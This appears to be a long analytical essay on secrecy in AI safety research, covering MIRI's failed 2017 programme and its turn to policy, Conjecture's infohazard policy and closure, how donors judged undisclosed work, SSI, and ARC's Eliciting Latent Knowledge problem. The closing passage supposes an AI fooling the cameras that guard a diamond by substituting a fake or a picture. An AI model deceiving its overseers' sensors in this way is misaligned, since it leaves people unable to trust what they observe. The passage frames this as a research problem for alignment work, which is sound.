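In the review of 2018, MIRI blamed some of the delay on the usual difficulties of writing software. By December 2019, Soares was describing a more general problem. He had spent more time than he expected clearing up his own confusion, and he had expected more exciting results by then. He did say that he felt less confused each week than the week before. He and his colleagues would work on a difficulty for hours and then realise that they had been thinking about it wrongly. Sometimes they found that one tool, such as order theory (the mathematics of ranking things), was the right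 way to think about three problems that had seemed unrelated.

He still thought MIRI was on a productive track and would see such results "reasonably soon". MIRI planned to hire about ten more researchers by the end of 2021. He added that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of research. That may well be true, but it also meant that another year without results would be only weak evidence against the programme.

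A year later he and Yudkowsky had lost hope. MIRI did not identify a failed experiment or refuted theorem that changed their minds, but its account of 2020 suggests that a change in how its researchers worked may have helped. During the pandemic many of them lived and worked together in quieter places. MIRI reported that research there seemed to have shorter feedback cycles, and that people put more effort into experiments on the most important questions and changed direction more often. It described leaving the 2017 programme as the biggest of these changes of direction.

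MIRI's researchers recognised the problem themselves, without any known refutation from outside, and faster tests among themselves may have been one reason. But that explanation comes from the same people who had missed the problem, and a third year of slow progress might have been enough wherever they lived. An outside critic might have helped them see it sooner, but would have needed access to the work.

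MIRI publicly acknowledged the failure in the month when it would otherwise have asked donors for money. It held no formal fundraiser that winter and told donors it would wait until its plans were firmer. Some researchers left because the new direction did not suit their skills. Others moved to different experiments, and a few tried to rescue the old ones. Soares was among those who still had some hope for the underlying theory. He thought the team might yet find and correct a mistake in its approach, but this would take time away from the search for a better plan.

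### What other researchers could learn from the ending

In the announcement, MIRI named the programme, said that it had largely failed and admitted that its leaders did not know why. This was candid for an organisation that depended on donations, and nobody outside could have forced MIRI to disclose any of it.

It was less useful to someone choosing a research project. Suppose that in 2021 a small group wanted to look for its own alternative to gradient descent. If MIRI had failed through poor execution, a better-organised team might succeed. If the subject was too hard, the group should probably choose something else. If the theory was flawed, the group would want to know which part. The group could learn only that a well-funded team had spent about three years on something similar and found it too slow. That was a reason for some caution, but the group still would not know which designs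 MIRI had built or how they had fallen short.

*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* similarly complained that, in some areas, nobody outside MIRI really knows what it has tried, what failed or how. Yudkowsky had linked to some papers that he regards as failures, but they were about corrigibility, the problem of getting an AI to accept correction. MIRI does not seem to have published any technical account of the 2017 programme since it ended.

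MIRI might still have good reasons for silence. A method can fail as a route to safe AI and still contain an idea that would help someone build more powerful AI. A proper post-mortem would also have taken months from people who believed they had little time. But the case for secrecy is weaker after a failure than before it. Kwa said in 2023 that he was less worried about sharing most of his team's ideas because they had tried for a year without producing any impressive research. MIRI could at least have described the simplest designs that did not work, or said which of its early expectations turned out to be wrong.

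### The turn to policy

MIRI began cutting back its alignment research in late 2020. Over the next two years it continued to support the 2017 programme on a smaller scale while it looked for something better. In 2023 it turned to communications and policy, and it announced the new strategy in 2024. It said that alignment research, both its own and the wider field's, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. It still supported some of this research, but now thought an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended work on the most advanced AI.

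In 2018 Soares had written that outreach was not what MIRI did best, and that plenty of other people were doing it. Since then, the programme had failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been more impressive than some of the staff expected, which suggested that time was shorter, and politicians and the public were taking the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. At least one person at MIRI disagreed with the decision. They accepted that a push on policy could help in the short term, but thought MIRI could contribute most in the longer run through research.

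Most of the new work has to be public to serve its purpose. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), which proposes halting dangerous advances in AI capabilities while leaving people free to use today's safe applications. The team also published a draft treaty with notes, so critics can object to particular clauses. That December, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years and raised just over $1.8 million against a target of $6 million (MIRI, 2025).

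MIRI (2026) holds that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. In June 2026 MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI, and reported that the governance team would present six new papers at a leading machine learning conference. In October MIRI updated a memo collecting Chinese statements in favour of international cooperation on AI.

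## Conjecture's infohazard policy and the work done under it

Conjecture published its rules for keeping secrets in July 2022, four months after the company started. MIRI had explained its rule in an essay and left much of the detail to its researchers' judgement, but Conjecture released its internal document, including the names of the people in charge. Most of Conjecture's founders and early employees came from a very different tradition, having belonged to EleutherAI, a volunteer group that builds large language models and releases them for anyone to use, according to EA Forum's *Conjecture* (2022). Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, had co-founded EleutherAI in 2020 to reproduce GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had not released.

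Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up progress towards general AI, not merely embarrassing information. The obvious examples are code, techniques and theories that would train networks faster. Conjecture also wanted to hide that it was using, or even interested in, a fast training method from the published literature, because revealing this might draw other people's attention to the method.

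The policy makes some negative results hard to report. Suppose a team tries a published method for faster training, hoping it will also make networks easier to interpret, and finds that it doesn't. Reporting the failure would reveal that Conjecture had used the method, which could count as a leak.

### Secret, private and public

Conjecture sorted its projects into three levels.

| Level | Who may know | Who must agree to make it more open |
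|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals | Every member of the project, and the infohazard coordinator |
| Private | A looser group, such as all of Conjecture's staff | Every member of the project, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | |

The company applied these levels to whole projects rather than single ideas where possible, since it is easier to keep track of one secret than a hundred. It accepted that this would make more information secret than necessary. Each secret or private project had an access document, which listed who knew about it and any details they could share more widely. Staff could say they were working on something secret, but nothing more. Ideally, nobody without a need to know would learn how many secret projects existed. If someone asked directly, staff were supposed to admit that a policy prevented them from answering.

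Leahy was the infohazard coordinator, so he had access to everything. He and the project's leader chose the level of each new project. Members could propose telling another person, but Leahy settled any disagreement and could veto even a unanimous choice. He also judged whether a leak was deliberate, in which case the culprit would lose their job. If Leahy himself was suspected, his co-founder Gabriel Alfour would decide. One advantage for noticing failed bets was that the person who could stop a project always had the right to see it. But nobody else could compare all the secret projects and notice, for example, that two teams were stuck on the same problem.

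Anyone could ask to start a project in secret, and Leahy needed a good reason to refuse. Conjecture wanted secrecy to be the default for any new project that "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress". This default was narrower than MIRI's, which applied to most results regardless of subject, but the word "conceivably" made it cover a lot of research on neural networks.

Making a project public was much harder. Conjecture had in mind outside approvers including Yudkowsky, Christiano and Hubinger, though it was still asking people whether they would take part. These experienced researchers might well have spotted a flaw in a project while deciding whether it was safe to publish. But they would have seen the project only when its team wanted to publish it, and teams seldom want to publish work they have lost faith in.

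Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter, when project leaders would also check that their access documents were up to date. MIRI's rule had no such schedule. Conjecture's review covered the rules and the lists of names, but it did not require anyone to ask whether an old result was now safe to release.

### The arithmetic of leaks

If each of *n* people independently keeps a secret with probability *p*, they all keep it with probability *pⁿ*. Conjecture applied this formula to a company of 30 and concluded that a secret known to everyone would leak. The last row below gives Conjecture's figures, and the other rows use the same formula.

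| People who know | Each is 99% reliable | Each is 95% reliable | Each is 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 86% | 73% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 30 | 74% | 21% | 4% |

If each person is 99% reliable, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the secret is more likely to be kept than leaked. But 99% is a demanding standard, and each of 30 people would have to be about 99.65% reliable for a 90% chance that they all keep a secret. Conjecture noted that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years, but did not say what period its probabilities covered.

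Assuming independence probably makes the results too pessimistic. Colleagues learn their habits from each other, so they tend to be careful or careless together. Suppose a company's culture is equally likely to make everyone perfectly reliable or 90% reliable. Average reliability is still 95%, but the chance that all 30 people keep the secret rises from 21% to 52%. Cutting the list from 30 people to three still helps a great deal in most versions of the calculation.

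Unfortunately, keeping a project secret from colleagues also cuts the number of people who might notice that it cannot work. In the earlier model of detection, the insiders of a fully secret organisation took 2.5 years on average to find a fatal flaw. If colleagues outside the project team accounted for half of the insiders' detection rate, excluding them would double the average to five years. Conjecture restricted sharing within the company as well as with outsiders. MIRI's rule was at least supposed to let colleagues discuss ideas with each other straight away, though Soares held some of his back.

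Conjecture knew that its policy had drawbacks. In its list of considerations, it wrote that "99% of ideas are not solutions, they are brain food", and that their whole value came from being shared. It also accepted that people do better research when they can ask many colleagues questions. It still chose caution because it thought a leak could contribute to a catastrophe, and because it is usually impossible to tell in advance which leaks will be harmless.

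### Objections to delay and unanimity

When Conjecture posted the policy on a forum, several readers praised it, but one worried about delays. This reader argued that someone who has great power over a project but isn't in constant contact with it slows everything down. In the reader's hypothetical example, researchers had to wait for a busy coordinator before they could consult three people. Each conversation then helped the project a lot, and the team realised it could have finished two months earlier. The reader therefore thought the coordinator should have a duty to respond extremely quickly whenever a team was waiting.

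Conjecture told its staff that if they met a useful person at a short event, they still had to go through the full process before discussing a secret project with that person. It called the resulting delay "a feature and not a bug". The delay sets a sound project back a few weeks or months, but the loss could be much greater if the project is doomed, because the person at the event might have been able to explain why the idea fails.

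Another reader pointed out that requiring unanimous agreement makes a secret harder to relax as more people learn it. By Conjecture's own formula, if each member independently had a 90% chance of agreeing to relax a secret, everyone would agree 73% of the time in a team of three, 35% in a group of ten and 4% in a group of 30. A widely known secret is therefore likely to leak and very hard to relax by the official route.

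Real colleagues would discuss the matter and persuade each other, so agreement should be easier than that. Unanimity makes sense before publication, which is irreversible, but the case for it is weaker for a move from secret to private, which might only mean telling the rest of the company. The reader's suggestion that the requirement should grow more slowly than the group seems sensible.

A third reader asked Conjecture to report after six months on how the policy was working, but recognised that it might have trouble doing so without leaking something. Four months later, Conjecture reported that many people had praised the policy but no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar, and that it knew of only one that had done so privately. It did not describe how the policy had affected its own research.

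### Secrets that nobody writes down

Conjecture asked staff to share information about secret and private projects aloud and to avoid putting it in messages or documents. This is a reasonable way to prevent accidental leaks, because nobody can forward a spoken conversation to the wrong person, but it also leaves much less written material for a post-mortem.

Finding out why a project failed requires knowing what its researchers believed at each stage. If the researchers kept no notes, they have to rely on memory, and by then they know how the project ended. Even in a relatively open organisation, memories can conflict, as Shlegeris's and Greenblatt's do about when they began to doubt Redwood's interpretability work. A single dated message might have settled the question. In a secret project, reconstructing what people believed gets harder whenever someone leaves the company.

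Conjecture's teams kept code in restricted repositories, and access documents recorded who knew about each project. An investigator could probably work out which experiments a team had run. It would be harder to learn why the team chose them, what it expected to find, or whether anyone had warned that the approach could not work. A theoretical project with little code might leave almost no record.

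A short monthly note recording what the team expected, kept in the same restricted folder, would have preserved the most useful part. The note would have added some risk, but Conjecture already accepted a minor security risk from the access documents because it needed them to coordinate.

### The retrospective of November 2022

In the retrospective on its first eight months, Conjecture concluded that most of its efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". The projects it criticised were ones it had conducted in public.

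Researchers would like each neuron in a network to stand for one thing, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a problem called polysemanticity. Conjecture's interpretability team tried to get around this by studying polytopes instead of neurons. A polytope is a region of a network's possible inputs within which the whole network behaves like one linear formula. For example, a unit that outputs zero for any negative number and leaves positive numbers unchanged has two regions, which meet at zero. A large network contains many such units, which together divide its inputs into an enormous number of regions.

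The team found less polysemanticity in polytopes than in neurons, but could not say how this would help anyone interpret a network. Conjecture measured progress in interpretability by whether researchers could do something concrete that they could not do before. By this standard, it thought polytopes had negligible practical use, though they might still lead to something useful.

The company's best-known essay, *Simulators*, described models like GPT as simulators that can play many characters without being any one of them. The essay was popular, but experienced researchers who had already thought hard about such models did not find it helpful. Conjecture regretted spending months on one essay when it could have tested specific disagreements in short bursts of research. In this case, outsiders' reactions to published work seem to have contributed to the company's verdict.

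Publication also exposed a factual error. Conjecture had written about mode collapse, in which a model repeatedly gives nearly the same answer, and linked it to a training method based on human feedback. It later added a correction because OpenAI had not used that method on the model in question. In a private memo, a mistake like this can go uncorrected for a long time, since the people who know how OpenAI trained the model never read it.

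Conjecture said its publications were slow and over-polished because it had spent a few months making its research easy for funders to understand, and because its staff had not wanted to embarrass themselves. It called this "a bad policy" and promised to publish sooner, including work that was imperfect or "sometimes even stupid". It also replaced long projects with much shorter research cycles. It reported that the interpretability team had learned more in the previous two months than in the first six. The team then did some early work on sparse autoencoders, which other groups later tested.

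These admissions partly support Soares's argument for secrecy, because Conjecture's researchers had worked with an audience in mind and this had slowed them down. But Conjecture's remedy was to publish more, and earlier. A team that polishes a project for months before publication spends time preparing it for outsiders, who cannot find its flaws while it is still secret.

Conjecture's list of admitted failures does not show that its public work did worse than its secret work. The promise to publish sooner did not extend to infohazards, and the retrospective contains no assessment of any secret project, so the list would look the same even if every secret project had failed.

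Conjecture also judged itself by an unusually high standard. It wanted results that would make people say "woah, that really works", which few groups produce in their first eight months. A new academic team might have been content with a popular essay and a fresh way of looking at neural networks.

Money may also have influenced the change of direction. The EA Forum lists Sam Bankman-Fried among Conjecture's investors, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in the same month as the retrospective. Conjecture wrote that funding for alignment had been tight even before "recent events", and that it should have started building products and approaching venture capitalists earlier. It had lost confidence in some projects, but with more money it might have kept several others going instead of narrowing its work to one agenda.

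### Refine

Adam Shimi ran Refine, Conjecture's incubator for independent researchers, in 2022 to help people develop research agendas radically different from the existing ones. The five participants described their progress in a series of public posts. Most said the main benefit had been immersion in the field and a better understanding of what makes alignment hard. Conjecture concluded that Refine had been better at bringing people into the field than at producing research. It decided not to run another cohort in the foreseeable future and promised a short post-mortem for the next day.

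The company could reach this verdict quickly because Refine had a stated aim and a natural end. After one cohort, it could ask whether anyone had produced a radically different agenda, and outsiders could check by reading the participants' posts. It is less clear what the result implies for other incubators, because five people are a small sample and a longer programme or different participants might have produced something more original.

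### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture announced its next bet, cognitive emulation, on 25 February 2023. It proposed to build AI that reasons in steps people can follow. According to the summary on Longterm Wiki, the goal was to build systems with predictable limits rather than to align a general AI directly. Conjecture believed this would be far simpler and a useful step towards a full solution.

*What is Conjecture's research agenda?* illustrates the idea with chess. A successful system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". An ordinary chess program may search millions of positions, while a person considers only a few moves and thinks in terms of plans, such as attacking a badly defended king. If a program really played like a person, a strong player could follow its reasoning, find the step where it went wrong, and have some idea of what it could not do.

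Leahy had come to distrust interpretability, which starts from an opaque network. In a talk at MIT, he described obstacles to making it useful for safety and argued that by default it would probably do more harm than good. Cognitive emulation was closer to MIRI's 2017 programme, which also sought systems transparent from the start.

For the idea to work, the steps that people read must be the ones that produce the answer. A language model can reach an answer in one way and then write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it got there. Researchers could test for this by altering one intermediate step and checking whether the final answer changes as a reader would expect. They could then compare the system with an ordinary language model on the same task to see how much performance they had given up for clarity. If the loss is large, most developers will choose the opaque model.

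### From the 2024 roadmap to Conjecture's end

In December 2024, Conjecture published a roadmap for 2025 and beyond, which discussed software that grows too complicated to control and the need to trace where a system's reasoning came from. One section covered Voyager, a research system in which a language model learned to play the game *Minecraft* by writing small programs and saving the ones that worked. A person can read and test each saved program, even though the model that wrote it is opaque. But the model chooses which program to write and when to use it, so some of the reasoning stays hidden.

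One reader liked this part but thought the whole plan would take too long. The reader expected other companies to build general AI from ordinary language models while Conjecture worked carefully, and thought nobody had a convincing plan for an enforceable international pause. The reader wanted Conjecture to help make those models follow instructions, and argued that a system that reflected on its goals and kept them consistent might suppress its own bad impulses, as decent people do. Such a system might need to be only "51% aligned, not the 99.99%" that Leahy seemed to want.

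Leahy replied that cognitive emulation was meant to keep AI below the level of general AI, not to build it. With unlimited money and 200 years, he would have pursued a much deeper mathematical theory. He called his plan "a grubby engineering compromise" that met the minimum conditions for doing science. He thought anything more optimistic relied on luck, such as language models being nice for some unknown reason. The disagreement was mainly about whether ordinary training would produce systems that are safe enough. The reader complained that discussions of this question always ended in appeals to intuition. A working demonstration of cognitive emulation would have shown whether Leahy's alternative was practical, but it would not have settled that question.

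In March 2026, Leahy announced in a retrospective that Conjecture was closing and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. He had previously advised the organization. ControlAI's *Connor Leahy* lists him as US Executive Director, with a focus on policy.

This change was less abrupt than it may appear. Conjecture's leaders at first doubted that they could achieve much by coordinating with others, but by November 2022 they had changed their minds and were working directly on coordination. In 2024, Leahy wrote that all the technical alignment research in the world would be irrelevant if nothing stopped reckless developers from building dangerous systems. Someone who believes this has a good reason to move into policy even if their research is going well, so the closure alone is weak evidence that cognitive emulation had failed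 as a technical idea.

Outsiders had little other evidence to use. An anonymous critique of Conjecture appeared in 2023, but most of the public material on cognitive emulation was descriptions, plans and arguments. The company does not seem to have published a comparison between a cognitive emulation system and an ordinary language model, or a test of whether the system's visible steps produced its answers. Critics had no results to dispute, though they could say that the plan was too slow or unnecessary, as the reader of the roadmap did.

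Any secret projects would be even harder to assess now. The 2022 rules had no expiry date for secrets, even if the company closed, and former members who now work elsewhere have little reason to seek everyone's permission to describe a failed project.

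## What outsiders could tell about undisclosed work

Donors decided every year whether to keep funding MIRI's private research, which few of them, if any, could read. They could judge it by MIRI's annual reports, its older papers and whatever its staff would tell them in conversation. Researchers choosing a project and people thinking of applying for a job had much the same evidence.

### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

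Open Philanthropy found MIRI hard to judge even when its research was public. In 2016 it gave MIRI only $500,000 because it doubted MIRI's approach and had trouble evaluating the technical quality of the results. In October 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

The main reason for the increase was one very positive review of MIRI's mathematical work on logical induction. The reviewer was an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was as excited about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical after weighing its technical advisers' arguments, but it now saw a "nontrivial chance" that the research would turn out to be extremely valuable.

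Open Philanthropy made two more grants to MIRI after the nondisclosure rule of November 2018. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records $2,652,500 over two years, awarded in February 2019 and topped up that November. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended another $7,703,750, which presumably covered more than one year, since only $4.38 million of its money went to MIRI in 2020. Both times it wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as it had in past write-ups, and that a committee had set the amount. It did not mention any result from the new programme. The two grants came to about $10.4 million, nearly three times the 2017 grant, but the expert review that Open Philanthropy had described publicly covered work from before the rule.

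Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how the grant amounts were set. Staff and trusted outside advisers read material the organisations had submitted, discussed it, and each proposed a way to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy then averaged the proposals, so one enthusiast could have a large effect. If four members would give $1 million and a fifth would give $6 million, the grant is $2 million, twice what most of the committee wanted.

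Open Philanthropy did not say whether the committee had seen any of MIRI's private results. It admitted that it was not vetting these organisations as thoroughly as it would have liked, and that individual donors sometimes seemed to overestimate how deeply it had looked into them. A small donor who took the grants as a sign that somebody had inspected the secret research would have been guessing. Open Philanthropy still had a reasonable case for the grants, because a funder that hopes for a few very large successes can back a team for its earlier work and its unusual way of thinking.

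### A reviewer who stopped giving

One independent reviewer published a long comparison of AI safety organisations every year to help donors weigh each one's research against its budget. The 2018 edition came out a month after MIRI announced its rule. The reviewer had found MIRI's earlier research impressive, but MIRI had published little beyond a few pieces that year.

The reviewer did not want donors to push MIRI into releasing dangerous ideas. But MIRI might also have been silent because it had produced nothing worth publishing, because its researchers enjoyed believing that they had exciting secrets, or because it was doing something it wanted to hide. MIRI was generous with its time when the reviewer asked questions, but the reviewer could not tell from conversation which explanation was right. Major donors could have solved this by reading the secret work and vouching for it. If MIRI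 had such an arrangement, it had not told the reviewer. The reviewer, who had donated to MIRI for many years, decided against giving again because of the lack of disclosure, and also because MIRI had a large budget and reserves.

A year later, MIRI reported that its progress had been slower than expected. The reviewer gave this little weight, arguing that such reports mostly reflect an organisation's optimism or salesmanship. A commenter replied that a cheerful report would have been more worrying. The commenter has a point, because an organisation that depends on donations risks losing them when it reports disappointing results. MIRI's 2019 report turned out to be a useful, if mild, warning.

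The same commenter worried about planning around MIRI for five years and then learning that its researchers had increasingly realised the work was doomed. To reduce that risk, the commenter wanted MIRI to write up at least a few clear results. MIRI admitted failure only a year later.

The commenter also doubted that openness had brought MIRI much scrutiny. Most academics and companies had ignored its published work. A few researchers, including Christiano, had engaged with it and said they did not see why it would succeed. The commenter thought that seeing more of the research would not have led to much stronger criticism unless one of these researchers could prove that the work would fail. This supports Soares's view that few outsiders would have helped. Open Philanthropy's experience is some evidence against that view, since one well-qualified reader of one published result changed a multimillion-dollar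 decision. But that reader was favourable, so this is not an example of an outsider finding a fatal flaw.

### How much silence counts as evidence

A donor might take a team's silence as a bad sign, reasoning that a successful team would have published something by now. The strength of that evidence depends on how often successful teams stay silent.

Suppose that of 1,000 secret research programmes, 300 will succeed and 700 will fail, and that 95% of the failing ones publish nothing, which makes 665 silent failures. If 90% of the succeeding ones also publish nothing, there are 270 silent successes, and a silent programme has a 270 in 935 chance of being a success, or 29%. The donor started at 30%, so has learned almost nothing from the silence. If only 30% of the succeeding programmes publish nothing, there are 90 silent successes, and the chance falls to 90 in 755, or 12%.

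In general, if *p* is the chance of success before the donor considers the silence, *s* is the chance that a succeeding programme stays silent and *f* is the chance that a failing one does, the new estimate is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The same invented numbers show how much a donor would learn if the programme did publish significant results.

| Succeeding programmes that stay silent | Estimate after silence | Estimate after publication |
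|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29% | 46% |
| 30% | 12% | 86% |

MIRI's rule covered most results, good or bad, so its donors were probably closer to the first row. Silence might even have been slightly encouraging, because MIRI feared that its best ideas would also be the most dangerous. If 98% of programmes that are succeeding stay silent for that reason, the estimate rises to 31%.

Outsiders may also learn little from more years of silence, because a policy that hides a success in the first year will probably hide it in the third. If each year were an independent test, three silent years would reduce the estimate to 27% in the first case and about 1% in the second. A donor could therefore stop giving without believing that silence meant failure, because silence gave no reason to prefer MIRI to a group whose work the donor could read.

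### What other researchers objected to and misunderstood

Outsiders could still criticise MIRI's stated aims. Under Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a forum post linking to the announcement, one reader doubted that any replacement for neural networks would be easy to understand, because a system that recognises pictures of cats has to be very complicated, whatever it is built from. The reader wondered whether small reusable parts, each about the size of a human thought, could make the complexity manageable. This was a fairly specific objection to a transparent alternative to gradient descent, but the reader had no way to find out whether MIRI's researchers had a good answer or had already tried small reusable parts and given up.

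Another reader thought MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimisation" in two senses. In machine learning, the word usually means finding the highest or lowest value of a function. MIRI also used it for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences, and the reader argued that the methods for the two have little in common.

A student who planned a dissertation on AI systems with limited impact expected it to be frustrating to duplicate insights that MIRI already had, but understood MIRI's reasons for secrecy and thought it might be beneficial. Duplication can be useful. The reader who had objected to MIRI's use of "optimisation" also said that NASA has three teams write the same software separately because they are unlikely to make the same mistake, and suggested having several independent AI safety teams for the same reason. NASA runs the three programs side by side and goes with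 the majority. Secrecy also keeps teams independent, but nobody could compare the student's results with MIRI's.

After MIRI gave up on the 2017 programme, some people who followed its work were unsure what had ended. One forum post took the 2020 announcement to mean that MIRI was giving up its approach to agent foundations, its older and mostly public mathematical research on how an ideal agent would reason. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI was scaling back the newer directions and continuing the older work. The poster explained that they had meant the term broadly, to cover any research into the foundations of agency, so the disagreement was partly about terminology. But MIRI had described the 2017 programme only by its themes, which made the mistake easy to make.

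In a thread well over a year after the public acknowledgement, a MIRI employee wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed. This surprised one reader, who had thought that MIRI was still pursuing logical induction, new theories of decision-making and an AI that would act on what people would want if they understood more, and that none of this had reached a dead end. The employee answered that some of the research was still producing results, but too slowly for the time MIRI's leaders thought was left. Two threads are weak evidence about the whole field, but they show that the acknowledgement had not made the position clear to everyone interested.

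### What former staff could add

People who have worked at an organisation can describe how it does research even when they cannot describe the research itself. In *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience*, an interviewer said that earlier conversations about MIRI all had a similar "confidentiality-cloud" around them. The interviewer had heard similar complaints before but knew few details, so was not confident about which changes would help.

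Another participant had heard former employees complain about having to build one piece of a project without knowing what it was for. Kwa had heard this too, but nobody gave his own team a piece to build, and it had to find a part of the alignment problem to work on almost from scratch.

Kwa had joined partly because he thought Soares might understand ways for alignment to fail that everyone else was neglecting, but he found out that ARC was already thinking about them. Outsiders can easily overestimate how original private ideas are, since they can't check how much those ideas overlap with published work. Kwa also regretted that his own team had paid so little attention to outside work. Some of its research concerned symbolic AI, and he thought it should have engaged with more of that field's modern descendants.

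His teammates disagreed about how much secrecy mattered. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, thought the rules were basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. He agreed that the project had failed if it was meant to solve any part of alignment, and he guessed that poor communication with Soares had made it about twice as slow. Peter Barnett, whose view was between theirs, thought the team had often lost months to work that Soares did not consider promising, and that a clearer statement of the goal could have prevented this.

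Kwa also said that Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone had taken a mistaken approach. Kwa believed the team had learned from this to voice less disagreement. The participants wrote the dialogue without Soares and asked him to comment afterwards.

Gillen and Barnett confirm that the project had communication problems, but not that secrecy caused its failure. Their experience also can't explain the failure of the 2017 programme, which had different staff and involved much more engineering.

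### The 2023 critique of Conjecture

Outsiders had more evidence about Conjecture's work, because the company published a fair amount of its early research. In June 2023, two anonymous critics assessed the company in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. One was a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years of experience, and the other had no technical background. They feared that signing the critique would hurt their careers.

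They considered most of Conjecture's published research poor. They thought that even taken together, it would at best meet the standard for a workshop paper, which is lower than for a main conference paper. They complained of unclear assumptions, selective evidence and overconfidence. They also compared Conjecture unfavourably with Redwood, and thought Conjecture was underperforming ordinary academic groups given the roughly $10 million it had raised in 2022.

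The critics sent Conjecture a draft and published its response with the critique. Conjecture told them it was much more excited about cognitive emulation, its new bet, than about its earlier research. The critics still gave the earlier research a lot of weight, since a track record is one of the best guides to future results. That is fair, but it means their harshest technical judgements concerned work Conjecture had already dropped.

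The critics found cognitive emulation much harder to assess. It looked extremely ambitious, and Conjecture was withholding details under its infohazard policy. Several people had asked online for a concrete research path and the assumptions behind the plan, but had received no answer. The critics suggested that Conjecture show any dangerous details to a few trusted researchers. Their scepticism was reasonable given what they could see, but Conjecture might have had a good unpublished plan that would have resolved it.

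| Criticism | Evidence | Could readers check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Published research was weak | Conjecture's essays and posts | Yes |
| Cognitive emulation was probably too hard | A public outline without the details | Only in part |
| Secrecy kept staff from judging the company's strategy | The published infohazard policy | The rules, but not their effects |
| Conjecture misrepresented itself to funders and governments | Mostly confidential accounts | Mostly no |

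Like MIRI's donors, readers of the last criticism had to judge without seeing the details. The critics could not give them because their sources had asked for confidentiality, and they acknowledged that this made it difficult for Conjecture to answer.

Conjecture and its critics disagreed even about the published work. Conjecture thought it had spent too much effort making its work polished and easy to follow, while the critics found many of the posts hard to understand and thought Conjecture published too readily. Because the posts were public, readers could judge for themselves who was right.

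The critics also noted that many of the interpretability researchers had left after the company changed direction. Outsiders can often see departures even when they cannot see research, but the reasons are usually unclear. People who want to do interpretability may leave a company that stops doing it, whatever they think of the new plan.

### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company works on capabilities and safety together, and calls a safe superintelligence its only goal and product. It published no research in its first two years, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

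JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report on SSI in early 2025, when it had about 20 employees and investors valued it at $30 billion. SSI discouraged staff from naming it on LinkedIn. Job candidates had to put their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks signals, before entering the office. Sutskever had told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb" and saw early signs of promise. His reputation was the main reason investors gave SSI money.

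In July 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in SSI. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that SSI expected to have ten times as much computing power within a year. Nvidia said it had first obtained "rare access into the company’s closely guarded research", according to Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026). This is better evidence than Sutskever's word, because a technically expert company looked at the research and then agreed to invest. But Nvidia also sells the chips SSI needs, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* suggests that SSI will probably repay the investment by buying them. If so, Nvidia could profit from the deal even if Sutskever's ideas about alignment are wrong.

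SSI had said it would release no products before it reached superintelligence. An outsider who believed this could learn almost nothing from its silence, as in the first row of the table on silent programmes. In August 2026, an investor said SSI planned to release its first model that month. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, announced he had access to the most important new model of the year, but did not say who had made it. Globes reported speculation that SSI's model could update itself while reading a document, and so keep learning after its training. The experts Globes cited were not at all certain that SSI had made AI safer.

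No release seems to have followed by mid-September. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* puts SSI's total reported funding at $8 billion and cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 AI research labs founded over two years. Fewer than 35% of them had released a commercial product, but slightly more than half had published some code, so SSI's lack of published research is more unusual than its lack of a product.

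If SSI releases a model, outsiders can test its abilities within days. They will need longer to learn whether Sutskever's approach to alignment works, because a model can behave well in tests for reasons unrelated to its designers' theory, and SSI has not published the theory.

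## ARC's public search for counterexamples

In December 2021, eight months after Christiano announced ARC, the organisation published the problem it most wanted to solve, its own attempted solutions, and why it thought each one failed. A few weeks later, it offered members of the public money for better solutions.

### The diamond and the camera

The problem is how to get a model to report what it knows when its sensor readings are misleading. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates it with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has too many sensors and moving parts for people to operate. A neural network called the predictor takes in the camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose predicted video they like.

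Some actions lead to a video that looks fine even though the diamond is gone. The AI might swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of it in front of the camera. But the predictor could hardly forecast the resulting video unless it internally represented the fake or the picture. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means training the model to report this latent knowledge honestly. Extra cameras would help for a while, but the AI that is supposed to protect the diamond might find a plan clever enough to fool them all.

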